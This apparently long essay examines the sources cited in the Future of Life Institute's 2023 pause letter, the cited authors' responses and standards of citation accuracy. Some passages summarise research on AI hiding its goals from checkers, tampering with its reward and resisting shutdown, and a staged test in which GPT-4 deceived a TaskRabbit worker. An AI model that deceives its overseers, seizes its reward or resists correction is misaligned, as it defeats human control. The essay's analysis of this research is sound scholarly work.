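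Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen gave that presentation at an online workshop on AI safety in early 2022. Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2022), in *The AAAI-22 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, list Richard Mallah of FLI among the organisers. Mallah had therefore helped to run an event where the two explained, a year before the letter, that their argument did not depend on AGI, though he may never have read their paper or had anything to do with footnote 1.

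### What Dori-Hacohen told Reuters

Reuters worded Dori-Hacohen's objection in two ways. In an early version of its story, which the news site Our Today reprinted on 31 March, Reuters wrote that she "also took issue with her work being mentioned in the letter". In a copy on The Star's website, it wrote that she agreed with some of the letter's points "but took issue with the way in which her work was cited".

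The Star's copy is probably the later of the two, because it credits an additional editor and quotes the joint statement by Gebru and her colleagues, which the early version lacks. It still describes FLI as primarily funded by the Musk Foundation, so it predates the correction. Yet the corrected Reuters story has the shorter wording about Dori-Hacohen and no joint statement. Reuters seems to have corrected the older text, which would explain why the version that looks most authoritative omits her partial agreement with the letter.

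The two wordings describe different complaints. Dori-Hacohen may have wanted nothing to do with the letter if she objected to "being mentioned", but she could have accepted much of it and still thought the footnote misleading if she objected to "the way" FLI cited her. Both wordings are a reporter's paraphrase, and Reuters did not directly quote her saying that FLI had misused the paper. The fuller wording is more likely to be right, because an editor had little reason to add a partial agreement that made the story less dramatic unless she had expressed one. Qwoted's *Shiri Dori-Hacohen*, a profile for journalists looking for experts to quote, also mentions the letter's citation of her work alongside her awards, which would be strange to advertise if she had objected to any mention at all.

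Other outlets repeated whichever version of Dori-Hacohen's response they had. Fox Business reported that she agreed with some points in the letter but disagreed with "how her research was used". PC Gamer left out the agreement and said she had "similarly harsh words" to Mitchell's, then quoted her remark that AI need not reach human-level intelligence to make the risks worse. That remark isn't harsh, and it is the main argument of her paper with Bucknall.

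It is also the only remark in the Reuters story that bears directly on the citation. FLI had cited Dori-Hacohen's paper for a sentence about AI with human-competitive intelligence, and a reader who saw only the footnote could easily suppose that she and Bucknall had warned about such AI. She also told Reuters that some non-existential risks are "really, really important" but don't get "the same kind of Hollywood-level attention". This point about priorities is closer to Mitchell's criticism of the letter than to the argument of her own paper, which asks for attention to existing AI because it might add to existential risk. Neither remark implies that the letter's opening sentence is false.

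She criticized Musk more sharply. The letter had warned of machines spreading "propaganda and untruth", and she called it "pretty rich" for him to have signed it, since the civil society group Common Cause and others had reported that misinformation rose on Twitter after he bought the company. Twitter was also about to charge new fees for access to its research data. "We're operating with one hand tied behind our back," she told Reuters, referring to her own laboratory and others that study misinformation. The Star's copy leaves out the passage about data.

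Musk's conduct at Twitter is relevant to Dori-Hacohen's research, though not to whether FLI cited her accurately. The path from news feeds to pandemics depends on how misinformation spreads through social media, which researchers cannot easily measure without the platforms' data.

Bucknall seems to have made no public comment on the letter, so of the two authors, only Dori-Hacohen can be counted among FLI's critics.

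### An award for a different paper, and later work

Qwoted states that Dori-Hacohen's "AI safety & ethics work" won the AI Risk Analysis Award at a workshop on machine-learning safety and "was cited" in the pause letter, but these were two different papers. According to UConn's *Keirans, Hazan, Dori-Hacohen paper receives award* (2023), the prize went to "Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents", which she wrote with Aidan Kierans and Hananel Hazan. The workshop had set aside $50,000 for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, according to its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. The award is therefore not evidence of the cited paper's quality, but it does show that AI safety researchers valued her work before FLI cited any of it.

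Kierans, Hazan and Dori-Hacohen (2023), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, proposed measuring misalignment among people and AI systems as the probability that two agents picked at random from a group have conflicting goals on a given issue. In the simplest case, where every agent has one goal and any two different goals conflict, if six agents out of ten want one thing and four want another, the probability is 2 × 6 × 4 / 10², or 48%. The figure changes with the group and the issue. Facebook's software can serve its shareholders and Russian propagandists while working against other users, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is "aligned" without saying with whom and on what. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024), a later version, allows for partial conflicts and for goals that matter more to some agents than to others.

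In the 2023 version, Kierans and colleagues, including Dori-Hacohen, cite the paper she wrote with Bucknall to support the statement that existing AI systems cause or worsen misinformation, hate speech, bias and similar problems. FLI's sentence refers to human-competitive systems instead.

Two years after the letter, Dori-Hacohen and Mitchell, another of the objectors, co-wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which criticised the field's preoccupation with human-level AI. It argued that researchers disagree too much about what AGI is for it to guide their work, and asked them to choose more specific goals. This is consistent with Dori-Hacohen's comment to Reuters that AI can be dangerous before it reaches human-level intelligence, but a paper from 2025 can't establish what she thought of the footnote in 2023.

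### Support for the letter's three claims

The paper strongly supports the claim that the risks can be "profound". Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described several plausible ways in which AI could contribute to nuclear war, an uncontrolled pandemic and permanent dictatorship, which are plainly profound risks.

The paper gives less support to the claim that research has "shown" this. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen ran no experiments and calculated no probabilities. In the abstract, they call their central idea a "hypothesis", then write a few sentences later that the paper "demonstrates" the existence of causal pathways. "Hypothesis" is the better description, because they cited plenty of evidence that companies and governments were already using AI in harmful ways but relied on argument to connect those harms to existential catastrophe. FLI could reasonably include a position paper among its twelve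 works, but this one adds little proof.

The citation is weakest as support for a claim about AI with human-competitive intelligence. Recommender systems, surveillance cameras and cybersecurity software don't compete with people at general tasks, even in the loose sense FLI applied to GPT-4. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was at least about language models, so it fits this part of the claim better, although Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's concerns were much closer to FLI's.

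FLI could point to one passage in its defence. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen warned that states or technology companies in an arms race might cut corners on safety, and that if they were still doing so when somebody built AGI, the outcome could be catastrophic. A footnote adds that a race between companies "may arguably be occurring already". The passage closely resembles the letter's warning about laboratories in an out-of-control race, and it concerns AI at least as capable as people. But it takes up one paragraph of an eleven-page paper whose main purpose was to show that catastrophe doesn't require such AI.

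Still, the paper does not contradict the letter, because FLI did not write that only human-competitive AI is dangerous. It may also be reasonable to infer that stronger systems are dangerous if weaker ones are, but FLI did not state that inference. If FLI had left out "with human-competitive intelligence" and written that AI systems can pose profound risks to society and humanity, the sentence would have been close to a summary of what Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued.

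## The ten other works cited and their authors' positions

The other ten works in footnote 1 attracted little attention, although several fit the letter's opening sentence no better than the two whose authors objected.

### A survey of harms from language models

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had begun listing the harms that language models could cause well before ChatGPT appeared. The result was a long survey by 23 researchers. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas:

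| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | Stereotypes; worse performance for some languages and social groups |
| Information hazards | Leaking private data from the training text; correctly guessing private facts about someone |
| Misinformation | Bad medical or legal advice; loss of trust in shared information |
| Malicious uses | Cheaper disinformation; personalised scams; code for cyberattacks |
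| Human-computer interaction | Users who trust a human-like system too much; manipulation |
| Automation, access and environment | Worse jobs; damage to creative work; energy use |

They labelled a risk "observed" if it had already appeared, and "anticipated" if no one had yet shown that it occurs in the real world. These labels let a reader separate evidence from forecasts, which makes the survey unusually useful as a citation for what research has shown. Some of the risks, such as help with weapons or the erosion of shared trust in information, are serious enough to count as profound.

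The survey by Weidinger and colleagues can support FLI's sentence only if "human-competitive intelligence", again the difficult term, covers language models like GPT-4. They finished the survey in the summer of 2021 and excluded risks that depend on capabilities several years away. They also excluded risks from superintelligence as Bostrom describes it in the book that FLI lists second in the same footnote. They did this to limit their scope, not to dismiss Bostrom, and they referred readers to the literature on existential risk.

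Weidinger and colleagues also warned that presenting a chatbot as human-like can lead people to overestimate it and use it unsafely. Gebru had made much the same complaint about the letter's language. Zachary Kenton of DeepMind, a co-author of the survey, signed the letter, so a researcher could evidently hold that worry and still support a pause.

### Exposed tasks and lost jobs

The study of jobs, *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), came from OpenAI, whose GPT-4 FLI used as the limit for its pause. Three of the paper's four authors worked there. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 American occupations from a government-sponsored database. People and GPT-4 then judged whether each task was "exposed", meaning that a language model, or software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality.

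The best-known results are that about 80% of American workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19% could see at least half affected. The 19% figure depends heavily on how much additional software one assumes. By the human ratings, only 3% of workers have more than half their tasks exposed to the models alone, but up to 49% have half or more exposed once companies build tools on top of the models. The 19% comes from an intermediate measure, which gives half weight to tasks that need those tools. For example, a job might have ten tasks, with two exposed to the model alone and four more exposed only with extra software. Its score would be 20% counting the model alone, 40% on the intermediate measure and 60% with the extra software fully counted, so it would reach the 50% threshold only on the broadest measure.

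Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their measure of exposure does not distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that displaces them. For example, if a lawyer can draft a contract in half the time, the firm may take on more clients or employ fewer lawyers, and the exposure score is the same either way. The researchers did not forecast how quickly employers would adopt the models or estimate unemployment.

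Their study therefore only partly fits the opening sentence. It is about models like GPT-4 doing ordinary human work, which is close to what FLI seems to have meant by "human-competitive", and it contains a lot of data. But little of it is about danger. The abstract mentions "considerable economic, social, and policy implications", which could be good, bad or both. The study would have been a better citation for FLI's later question about automating away all the jobs.

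Even there, the study gives awkward support to a pause. In the August 2023 version, Eloundou and colleagues expected the models' economic effects to keep growing "even if we halt the development of new capabilities today", because businesses would still be working out how to use the models they had.

### The works on advanced AI

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the best-known version of an argument that appears in most of the remaining works. A machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable machine could pursue almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the machine would have reason to acquire resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, and it might behave well until it was strong enough to stop cooperating. Bostrom develops this philosophical argument through thought experiments rather than tests of real systems.

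Russell, a computer scientist, reached a similar conclusion in *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers. He argued that his field had made a basic mistake by building machines to pursue fixed objectives, because people cannot write down everything they care about. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from people's behaviour. This uncertainty would give the machines a reason to accept correction. The book explains some mathematical results in plain language, but its main argument is about where existing methods would lead.

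Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is also philosophical, but he stated his premises separately and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. They concern machines that outperform the best people at powerful skills such as research, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans with an understanding of their own situation. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such machines (65%).
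2. People will have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the machines in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

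Multiplying these six probabilities, which are all Carlsmith's own judgements, gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. Listing them separately makes it easy to see where one disagrees with him. For example, changing the third from 40% to 10% lowers the result to just over 1%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo asked how the training methods that laboratories use might produce such behaviour. Developers reward a model for answers that human raters like. The model could learn to exploit the raters' mistakes, acquire goals that persist in new situations, and conceal those goals while anyone is checking. Ngo cited experiments that bear on some of these steps, but nobody had observed the whole sequence, and his paper is mostly a conceptual argument.

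*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, comes closest to a formal argument. Suppose a screen displays a number for how well things are going in the world, and a camera reads that number and sends it to an AI agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits equally well with the theory that it should raise the number on the screen and the theory that it should raise the number the camera sees. A capable agent would find it worthwhile to test which is right, for example by holding a sheet with a high number on it in front of the camera. If this raises its reward, the agent has a reason to keep the sheet there and to stop people from removing it. Cohen and his colleagues listed the assumptions this conclusion depends on and conceded that most of them are open to dispute.

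Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* is a practical guide that borrows methods from fields that manage dangerous technology. It suggests how researchers can judge whether a project makes a catastrophe more or less likely, including whether "safety" work is just making AI more powerful. It also lists hazards such as weaponisation, deception and the pursuit of power, which it describes as "speculative". That description was reasonable in 2022, but it makes the paper an awkward citation for a claim about what research has shown.

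The other two are popular books. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* is a work of reporting, based on interviews with researchers. It describes real incidents and experiments, mostly at second hand, including biased risk scores in American courts and a program that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to circle endlessly and collect points. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* opens with a fictional company that secretly builds a superhuman machine, then considers possible futures from utopia to extinction. It is a good introduction to the questions but the weakest evidence in the note.

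### What "shown by extensive research" can mean

Showing that AI "can" pose profound risks takes less evidence than predicting that it will. An engineer can show that a bridge could collapse by calculating its load. Even a 5% chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, Carlsmith's original estimate, is a profound risk and is enough for the sentence to be true.

But the engineer starts from measured strengths of steel, and the works on advanced AI have few comparable measurements. They give reasons to take a danger seriously, but the word "shown" fits only the research in the note on existing systems, such as Weidinger and colleagues' account of the risks they marked as observed.

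The works FLI cites give the most evidence of harm for AI that least fits the phrase "human-competitive", and the least for AI that clearly competes with people. *Superintelligence* doesn't fit the phrase well either, because it is mainly about machines far above the human level. Carlsmith, Ngo and Russell come closest on subject, but no single work supports all three parts of the letter's sentence well.

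The twelve works are also less independent of one another than they seem. Bostrom, Russell, Tegmark, Carlsmith, Ngo, and Cohen and his colleagues all rely on some version of the idea that a capable machine will seek power or control as a means to other goals, and the later writers build on the earlier ones. An objection to that idea therefore affects half the list. One such objection is that a model trained to imitate human writing may not pursue any goal as persistently as Bostrom imagined. Ngo's paper has the best reply, since he began with such a model and tried to explain how further training could give it persistent goals. The citation should be judged by what these works contained in March 2023, whatever later systems have done.

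By 2022 researchers had published experiments in which trained agents exploited flaws in their reward or pursued the wrong goal in unfamiliar surroundings. Christian and Ngo discuss some of these, but FLI cited none of the original experiments in footnote 1, though they would have been better evidence for the word "shown" than *Life 3.0* is.

### Hendrycks's support

Dan Hendrycks was the only cited author outside FLI and its advisers whom Reuters quoted defending the letter. He stood by its contents and said it was sensible to consider black swan events, which seem unlikely but would be devastating. This agrees with his paper on managing rare and extreme risks. His claim is more modest than FLI's, because it can be sensible to consider a danger that no research has yet shown to be real.

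Hendrycks's later conduct leaves little doubt about his position on the general issue. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, he founded the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He also became safety adviser to xAI, the company Musk launched that July. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reported that more than three years after the letter, Hendrycks was calling for a pause on training the most advanced AI. Max Hodak, an entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

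Hendrycks's support is evidence that the experts FLI cited had not turned against it as a group. But his support does not make the letter's citation of his paper any better, just as Mitchell's hostility to the letter did not make the citation of hers any worse. He also spoke only for himself, and the Reuters story does not mention his co-author, Mantas Mazeika.

### Who signed, and who helped with the draft

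The twelve works have 44 authors, counting only Ngo for his work, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) did. At least five of them signed the letter. FLI names Russell, Tegmark, Kenton and Osborne among its most prominent signatories, and said it had confirmed the names at the top of its list. A blog's copy of the early signatures, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), also includes a "Michael K. Cohen", a doctoral student at Oxford, which matches the lead author of the paper on reward. His signature is slightly less certain than the other four because false names got onto the early list.

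That copy has about 1,340 entries, including some duplicates, while the Future of Life Institute now counts 31,810 signatures. A cited author who signed later would not be on it. Some names on it could also be mistaken for those of cited authors. Frank Hutter is not the Marcus Hutter who wrote with Cohen, and the Francis Bucknall listed is a musician.

Two people connected to Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper appear on *List of Signatories in the Letter*. Otto Barten signed as director of the Existential Risk Observatory, where Bucknall had worked on the paper as an intern. Aidan Kierans, a graduate researcher at the University of Connecticut, co-wrote the prize-winning paper about misalignment with Dori-Hacohen. We can't tell from their signatures what Bucknall or Dori-Hacohen thought, but the signatures make it harder to describe the dispute as one between separate camps.

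Five of the 44 objected, and Hendrycks supported the letter without appearing on the early list. That leaves 33 people, including Bostrom, Carlsmith, Christian, Ngo and the jobs study's four authors, whose views did not appear in the press coverage. Some may have commented on social media or in talks that journalists did not report. Their absence from the coverage does not mean they consented, since an author may not have noticed the footnote, may have found it harmless, or may have disliked it but had other priorities. Those at OpenAI and DeepMind had another reason to keep quiet, because FLI was asking their employers to stop work.

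Laura Weidinger, lead author of the DeepMind survey, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in 2026, but this does not show whether she supported the 2023 letter. The 2026 statement, signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI research deliberately. In her comment, Weidinger criticised a "mindless race" without assurances about safety, governance or the public interest. FLI had also warned of a race, but it had asked for an immediate stop, while the 2026 statement asked for the means to slow down. Weidinger could have supported the later request and rejected the earlier one, or changed her mind in the three years between them.

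Two of the twelve works cited in footnote 1 are books by Tegmark, the president of FLI, which published the letter, and by Russell, whom FLI consulted on the draft. Experts often cite themselves, and it would be odd for a letter about controlling AI to leave out Russell's *Human Compatible* because he had advised on it. But a reader who sees "extensive research" is likely to assume that the research was done by people who weren't involved with the letter.

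FLI could have dealt with this by adding a few words to the note or by dropping *Life 3.0*, which contributes no evidence that the other works lack. Its epilogue tells the story of FLI's founding, so a reader who followed that reference looking for independent research would have found FLI's account of itself. The inclusion of Russell's book is easier to defend because the book argues at length about the risk named in the sentence.

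### The notes on GPT-4 and the OECD principles

FLI was more careful in footnote 3, which cites two sources for the statement that current AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". One is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Microsoft researchers posted online on the date FLI put on the letter. They had tried an early version of GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects, and found its performance close to human level on many of them. They admitted that their method was informal and partly subjective. They also found weaknesses in the model, especially in planning ahead.

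The other source is OpenAI's technical report. GPT-4 scored in around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, but in the bottom twentieth on Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. OpenAI wrote that the model was still less capable than people in many real situations. These results fit the letter's words "now becoming" fairly well. Both sources came from companies with a commercial interest in GPT-4, OpenAI as its developer and Microsoft as OpenAI's main investor, but the examples and scores are specific enough for readers to judge for themselves.

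OpenAI's report would also have been useful in footnote 1. With the report, the company published a "system card" on GPT-4's risks, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited in its FAQ. The FAQ used it for a case in which GPT-4, with prompting, tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. This was evidence of risk from a system that FLI considered nearly human-competitive. It is closer to the subject of the letter's opening sentence than anything in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, although a single deception in a staged test is not a profound harm.

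Footnote 4 mistakenly treats the OECD's AI principles as legal precedent. FLI had asked for safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and claimed that "ample legal precedent exists" for this. Its only example was the OECD principles, which it said "require" that systems function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk. FLI quoted the principles accurately, but they are a recommendation, adopted by the OECD in 2019, about what AI systems "should" do. Although more than forty countries had endorsed them by the time of the letter and they carry political weight, they are not legally binding, and nobody can take a developer to court for breaking them.

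The standards also differ. A rule against unreasonable risk allows reasonable risks, as car safety rules do. "Beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of proof in criminal trials, would forbid an AI system until its makers had removed all serious doubt about its safety. FLI may have been right to want the stricter test, but the OECD principles are not a precedent for it. Calling them "policy precedent" would have been accurate with a note that the proposed standard goes further.

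### All twelve works compared

The ratings below use "human-competitive" in FLI's loose sense, which includes GPT-4. They are based on each work's content, regardless of what its authors thought of the letter. "None reported" means that press coverage of the letter included no response from the author.

| Work | About human-competitive AI? | Supports "profound risks"? | Supports "shown by research"? | Authors' response |
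|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and colleagues | Partly | Well | Well | All four objected to the letter; Bender and Gebru also objected to the citation |
| Bostrom | Partly; mostly about superhuman AI | Well | Partly; philosophical argument | None reported |
| Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | Poorly | Well | Poorly; position paper | Dori-Hacohen objected to the citation but agreed with parts of the letter; none reported from Bucknall |
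| Carlsmith | Well | Well | Partly; philosophical argument | None reported |
| Christian | Partly | Well | Partly; reports other people's findings | None reported |
| Cohen and colleagues | Well | Well | Partly; formal argument from disputed assumptions | Cohen and Osborne signed; none reported from Hutter |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Well | Poorly | Partly; data on exposure, not on harm | None reported |
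| Hendrycks and Mazeika | Partly | Well | Poorly; guide to "speculative" hazards | Hendrycks stood by the letter; none reported from Mazeika |
| Ngo | Well | Well | Partly; conceptual argument | None reported |
| Russell | Well | Well | Partly; argument for general readers | Advised on the draft and signed |
| Tegmark | Partly | Well | Poorly; popular book | President of FLI; signed |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Partly | Well | Well, for the observed risks | Kenton signed; none reported from the other 22 |

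## What a citation claims: the institute's defence and research standards

The twelve works cited in footnote 1 fit the letter's opening sentence unevenly. How much this matters depends on what FLI was claiming by citing them. Tegmark, FLI's president, gave his account of that claim in the Reuters story of 31 March.

### Tegmark's reply

Asked about the criticism, Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He said of the footnote, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." He added that FLI was not claiming that the people it cited endorsed the letter, and that FLI did not endorse everything they thought.

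A writer who cites a work could be making any of three claims:

- **Support:** the work gives readers a reason to believe the sentence.
- **Endorsement of the sentence:** the work's authors agree with it.
- **Endorsement of the document:** the authors agree with the whole text that cites them.

Tegmark was right that citing researchers does not imply they endorse the whole letter, since it had a separate list for people who agreed with it. But he then said a citation does claim that they endorse the sentence it is attached to, when most researchers would claim only that the cited work supports that sentence.

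*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) defines an accurate reference as one that "supports or is in accordance with the statement by citing authors". *Micropublications*, a proposal for citing individual claims instead of whole papers, treats the support for a claim as a "warrant for belief". Neither definition mentions what the source's author thinks. For example, a historian can use a general's own dispatches to show that he lost a battle, even if the general always insisted that he had won it.

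Tegmark's standard is therefore stricter than the usual one. A writer who claims endorsement has to know what the cited researchers believe now, which may have changed since they published, and any of them can refute the claim by disagreeing. It's also a strange standard for research, because researchers can agree with a sentence that their own work gives no evidence for. For example, Tegmark no doubt agrees with the letter's opening, but that doesn't mean *Life 3.0* demonstrates it.

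FLI wrote that research had "shown" the risk, so the works it cited needed to support that claim. Calling the note a reading list instead would not have been an adequate defence, even though scientists cite for many reasons, some of them unscientific. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper about citation-checking software, summarises a 2019 review by Tahamtan and Bornmann that reports this range of reasons.

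### Whether the letter meets either standard

FLI did not meet Tegmark's standard, because it was claiming the agreement of four people who disagreed. Bender and Gebru had publicly rejected the sentence's description of AI before Reuters published his reply, and their two co-authors joined them in the statement of 31 March. Dori-Hacohen's case is less clear, because she could have thought the sentence true but misleadingly narrow.

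FLI had little evidence of endorsement for the other works either. Five of them had at least one author who signed or defended the letter, although some signatories disagreed with parts of the text. The books by Russell and Tegmark are the only works for which there is evidence that every author agreed. FLI could have found out whether the rest did by emailing each of the 44 authors.

The letter's citations fare better when judged on support. *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026), which describes a system for checking scientific citations, distinguishes between direct support, partial overstatement, a merely related topic, and irrelevance. None of the twelve works is irrelevant, and those by Carlsmith and Ngo come close to direct support. The two disputed citations are partial overstatements, and the jobs study is hardly more than a related topic on the question of danger.

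A lenient convention in research on citations would help FLI a little. Baethge once had to grade sentences of the form "for a long time psychiatrists have debated about" something. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source reporting that the debate was long, but Jergas and Baethge explain that he and his co-author accepted references that were only examples of the debate. By the same reasoning, each work in footnote 1 need only be an example of the "extensive research", but it would still have to be research on the kind of AI named in the letter's sentence.

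### From weaker systems to stronger ones

The best argument for citing work on existing AI is one that FLI did not make:

1. AI systems already in use can do serious harm.
2. A more capable system can do whatever a weaker one can, including the harm.
3. So AI with human-competitive intelligence can do at least as much harm.

This argument works well for deliberate misuse. If GPT-3 could fill an extremist message board with plausible posts, a model that writes better could fill it with more persuasive ones. The conclusion is also modest, since FLI wrote only that such AI "can" pose risks.

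The argument works less well for harm that comes from incompetence. Israeli police arrested a man because software mistranslated "good morning", and software as good as a human translator would probably have got it right. Better systems might still do more damage overall if people trust them with more important decisions and stop checking the results, but that further claim about how people behave needs its own evidence.

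The objectors' more basic disagreement with the argument, summarised on DAIR's website, was that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". For example, researchers might test a language model in a laboratory while a company uses the same model to reject job applicants without telling them. The model is equally intelligent in both places, but only the company is hurting anyone. A government could also harm more people with a crude program that wrongly cuts off benefits than with a highly intelligent one that it never uses. If harm depends mainly on such choices, ranking systems by intelligence is a poor way to find the dangerous ones.

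This objection doesn't defeat the argument, though, because a company that behaves the same way can automate more decisions and reach more people with a more capable model. The objectors can be right about who is responsible and the letter's sentence can still be true, because FLI did not say in it why such AI is dangerous.

So research on weaker systems supports the sentence, but only indirectly. The reader has to add the premise that systems do not become less harmful as they become more capable, which is doubtful for some harms and which the cited authors would not have chosen as the main point. FLI should have stated that premise.

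### What "human-competitive" suggests

A road-safety campaign might announce, "Cars with powerful engines can kill pedestrians, as research shows", and cite a study of drunk drivers in small cars. The sentence is true, and the study is relevant because a drunk driver in a powerful car can kill someone too. But readers would conclude that engine power is the problem, and the researchers, who blamed drink, would have good reason to complain.

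The philosopher Paul Grice called a suggestion of this kind an implicature. Listeners assume that a speaker mentions a detail because it matters, so they take more from a sentence than its literal meaning. One test for an implicature is whether the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. FLI could have written, without contradicting itself, that AI with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks "and so can much simpler AI". The sentence therefore doesn't literally say that intelligence is the source of the danger. But FLI did not withdraw that suggestion, and two sentences later it warned of "ever more powerful digital minds".

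In its opening sentence, FLI attributed "intelligence" to AI systems, which suggests more than good performance. In the next paragraph, it wrote that the systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", a claim about performance that an exam can test. Someone who denies that language models understand anything can still accept that GPT-4 passed an exam. Bender and Gebru's complaint about the citation is strong if they object to what the opening sentence suggests, and weaker if they mean that their paper contradicts its literal claim.

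### Twelve works in one note

FLI put the footnote mark in the right place, directly after "extensive research". *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) advises authors to place each reference at the claim it supports, not at the end of the sentence.

FLI did not say in the note what each work was meant to support, so it could defend any of them by pointing to whichever part of the sentence that work fits. This makes it hard to show that any single citation is wrong, even though none of the works supports the whole sentence well.

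A list of twelve also looks like a consensus. Bender and Bostrom disagree about what makes AI dangerous, but they are listed one after the other as if they agreed. Measurements of bias have the same standing in the list as Tegmark's story about a fictional company. A reader of footnote 1 learns little more than that the letter cites these works. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* describes a machine-readable vocabulary for labelling citations, in which the basic label, "cites", records only that a citation exists.

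### A rewritten opening sentence

The quickest repair would have been to delete "with human-competitive intelligence". FLI would have lost nothing by it, since the next paragraph makes the point about ability and has its own sources. "Shown" would still have been too strong for much of the list. A fuller revision would split the sentence up, so that each work supports only what its authors argued. The new opening runs down the left-hand column:

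| New text | Works cited | Comment in the note |
|---|---|---|
| Language models that companies already sell can repeat prejudices, leak private data and mislead people, | Bender and colleagues; Weidinger and colleagues | Reviews of evidence up to 2021. Bender and colleagues deny that such models understand language. |
| and AI now in use may make wars, pandemics and other catastrophes more likely. | Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen | A hypothesis, with plausible mechanisms but no estimate of their size. |
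| Language models could also change much of the work that people do. | Eloundou and colleagues | Measures which tasks the models could speed up. Does not predict job losses. |
| Some researchers argue that more capable systems could pursue harmful goals and escape human control. | Bostrom; Carlsmith; Cohen and colleagues; Ngo; Russell | Arguments about future systems, with chapter numbers for the books. Russell advised on this letter. |
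| (Further reading only) | Christian; Hendrycks and Mazeika; Tegmark | A work of reporting, a guide for researchers, and a popular book by FLI's president. |

FLI's wording for *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* leaves out the environmental and financial costs, which Bender listed among the risks the paper discusses in slides for a talk. FLI could have added them by making the sentence longer.

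This version is already much longer than the original, and less forceful. Its most alarming statement now begins "Some researchers argue", which is a weak opening for a campaign. But that wording reflects the evidence as it stood in March 2023, and readers could have decided for themselves whether the arguments justified a pause.

### How often researchers misquote one another

Careless citation is common in academic journals too. Researchers who study it use "quotation error" for a reference that doesn't support the statement it is cited for, even if the author quoted nothing directly. The term doesn't cover misspelt names or wrong page numbers. De Lacey and colleagues examined medical journals in 1985. One serious error they found was a statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in people with Korsakoff's syndrome, which cited a source that did not mention the syndrome. A minor one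 was "42 patients" where the source had "42 abscesses in 40 patients".

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 studies of this kind, covering about 7,000 references in medical journals. Investigators typically drew references at random, read the sources, and judged whether they supported the text. Overall, 25.4% of the references had some error and 11.9% had a major one. Total error rates in individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%.

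Part of that 25.4% comes from how researchers counted. Authors often cite the same source several times, so an article has more quotations than references. Say an article has 100 references, each used 1.56 times on average, and 24 of the resulting 156 quotations are wrong. Dividing those 24 errors by the number of references gives an error rate of 24%, when only about 15% of the quotations are wrong. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, recalculated the earlier results by quotation and got 14.5%.

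Baethge and Jergas's 2025 update covered 32,074 quotations from 46 studies published between 1984 and 2022. They estimated that 16.9% of the quotations were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. The error rate is much lower than the 2015 estimate because they changed how they counted. The new method gave a rate of 17.0% for the original 28 studies, and they found no trend over four decades. Their estimate may be too low, since the error rate was 21.5% in studies that reported the number of quotations and 12.7% in those where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate it.

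Citations in other fields are no more accurate. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mention a study that found 81.2% of 3,347 citations in psychology journals were accurate, and another that found errors in a quarter of 250 citations from prominent science journals.

### How a hypothesis becomes a fact

An error rate counts each citation separately, but errors can also build on one another. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, examined 242 papers and the 675 citations connecting them to trace the belief that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, also damages muscle in a disease called inclusion body myositis. Ten papers contained the main experimental data. The four that supported the belief received 94% of the 214 citations to this group,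 and the six with contrary or weaker findings received 6%. The influential reviews left out the contrary results, so most later authors probably never came across them.

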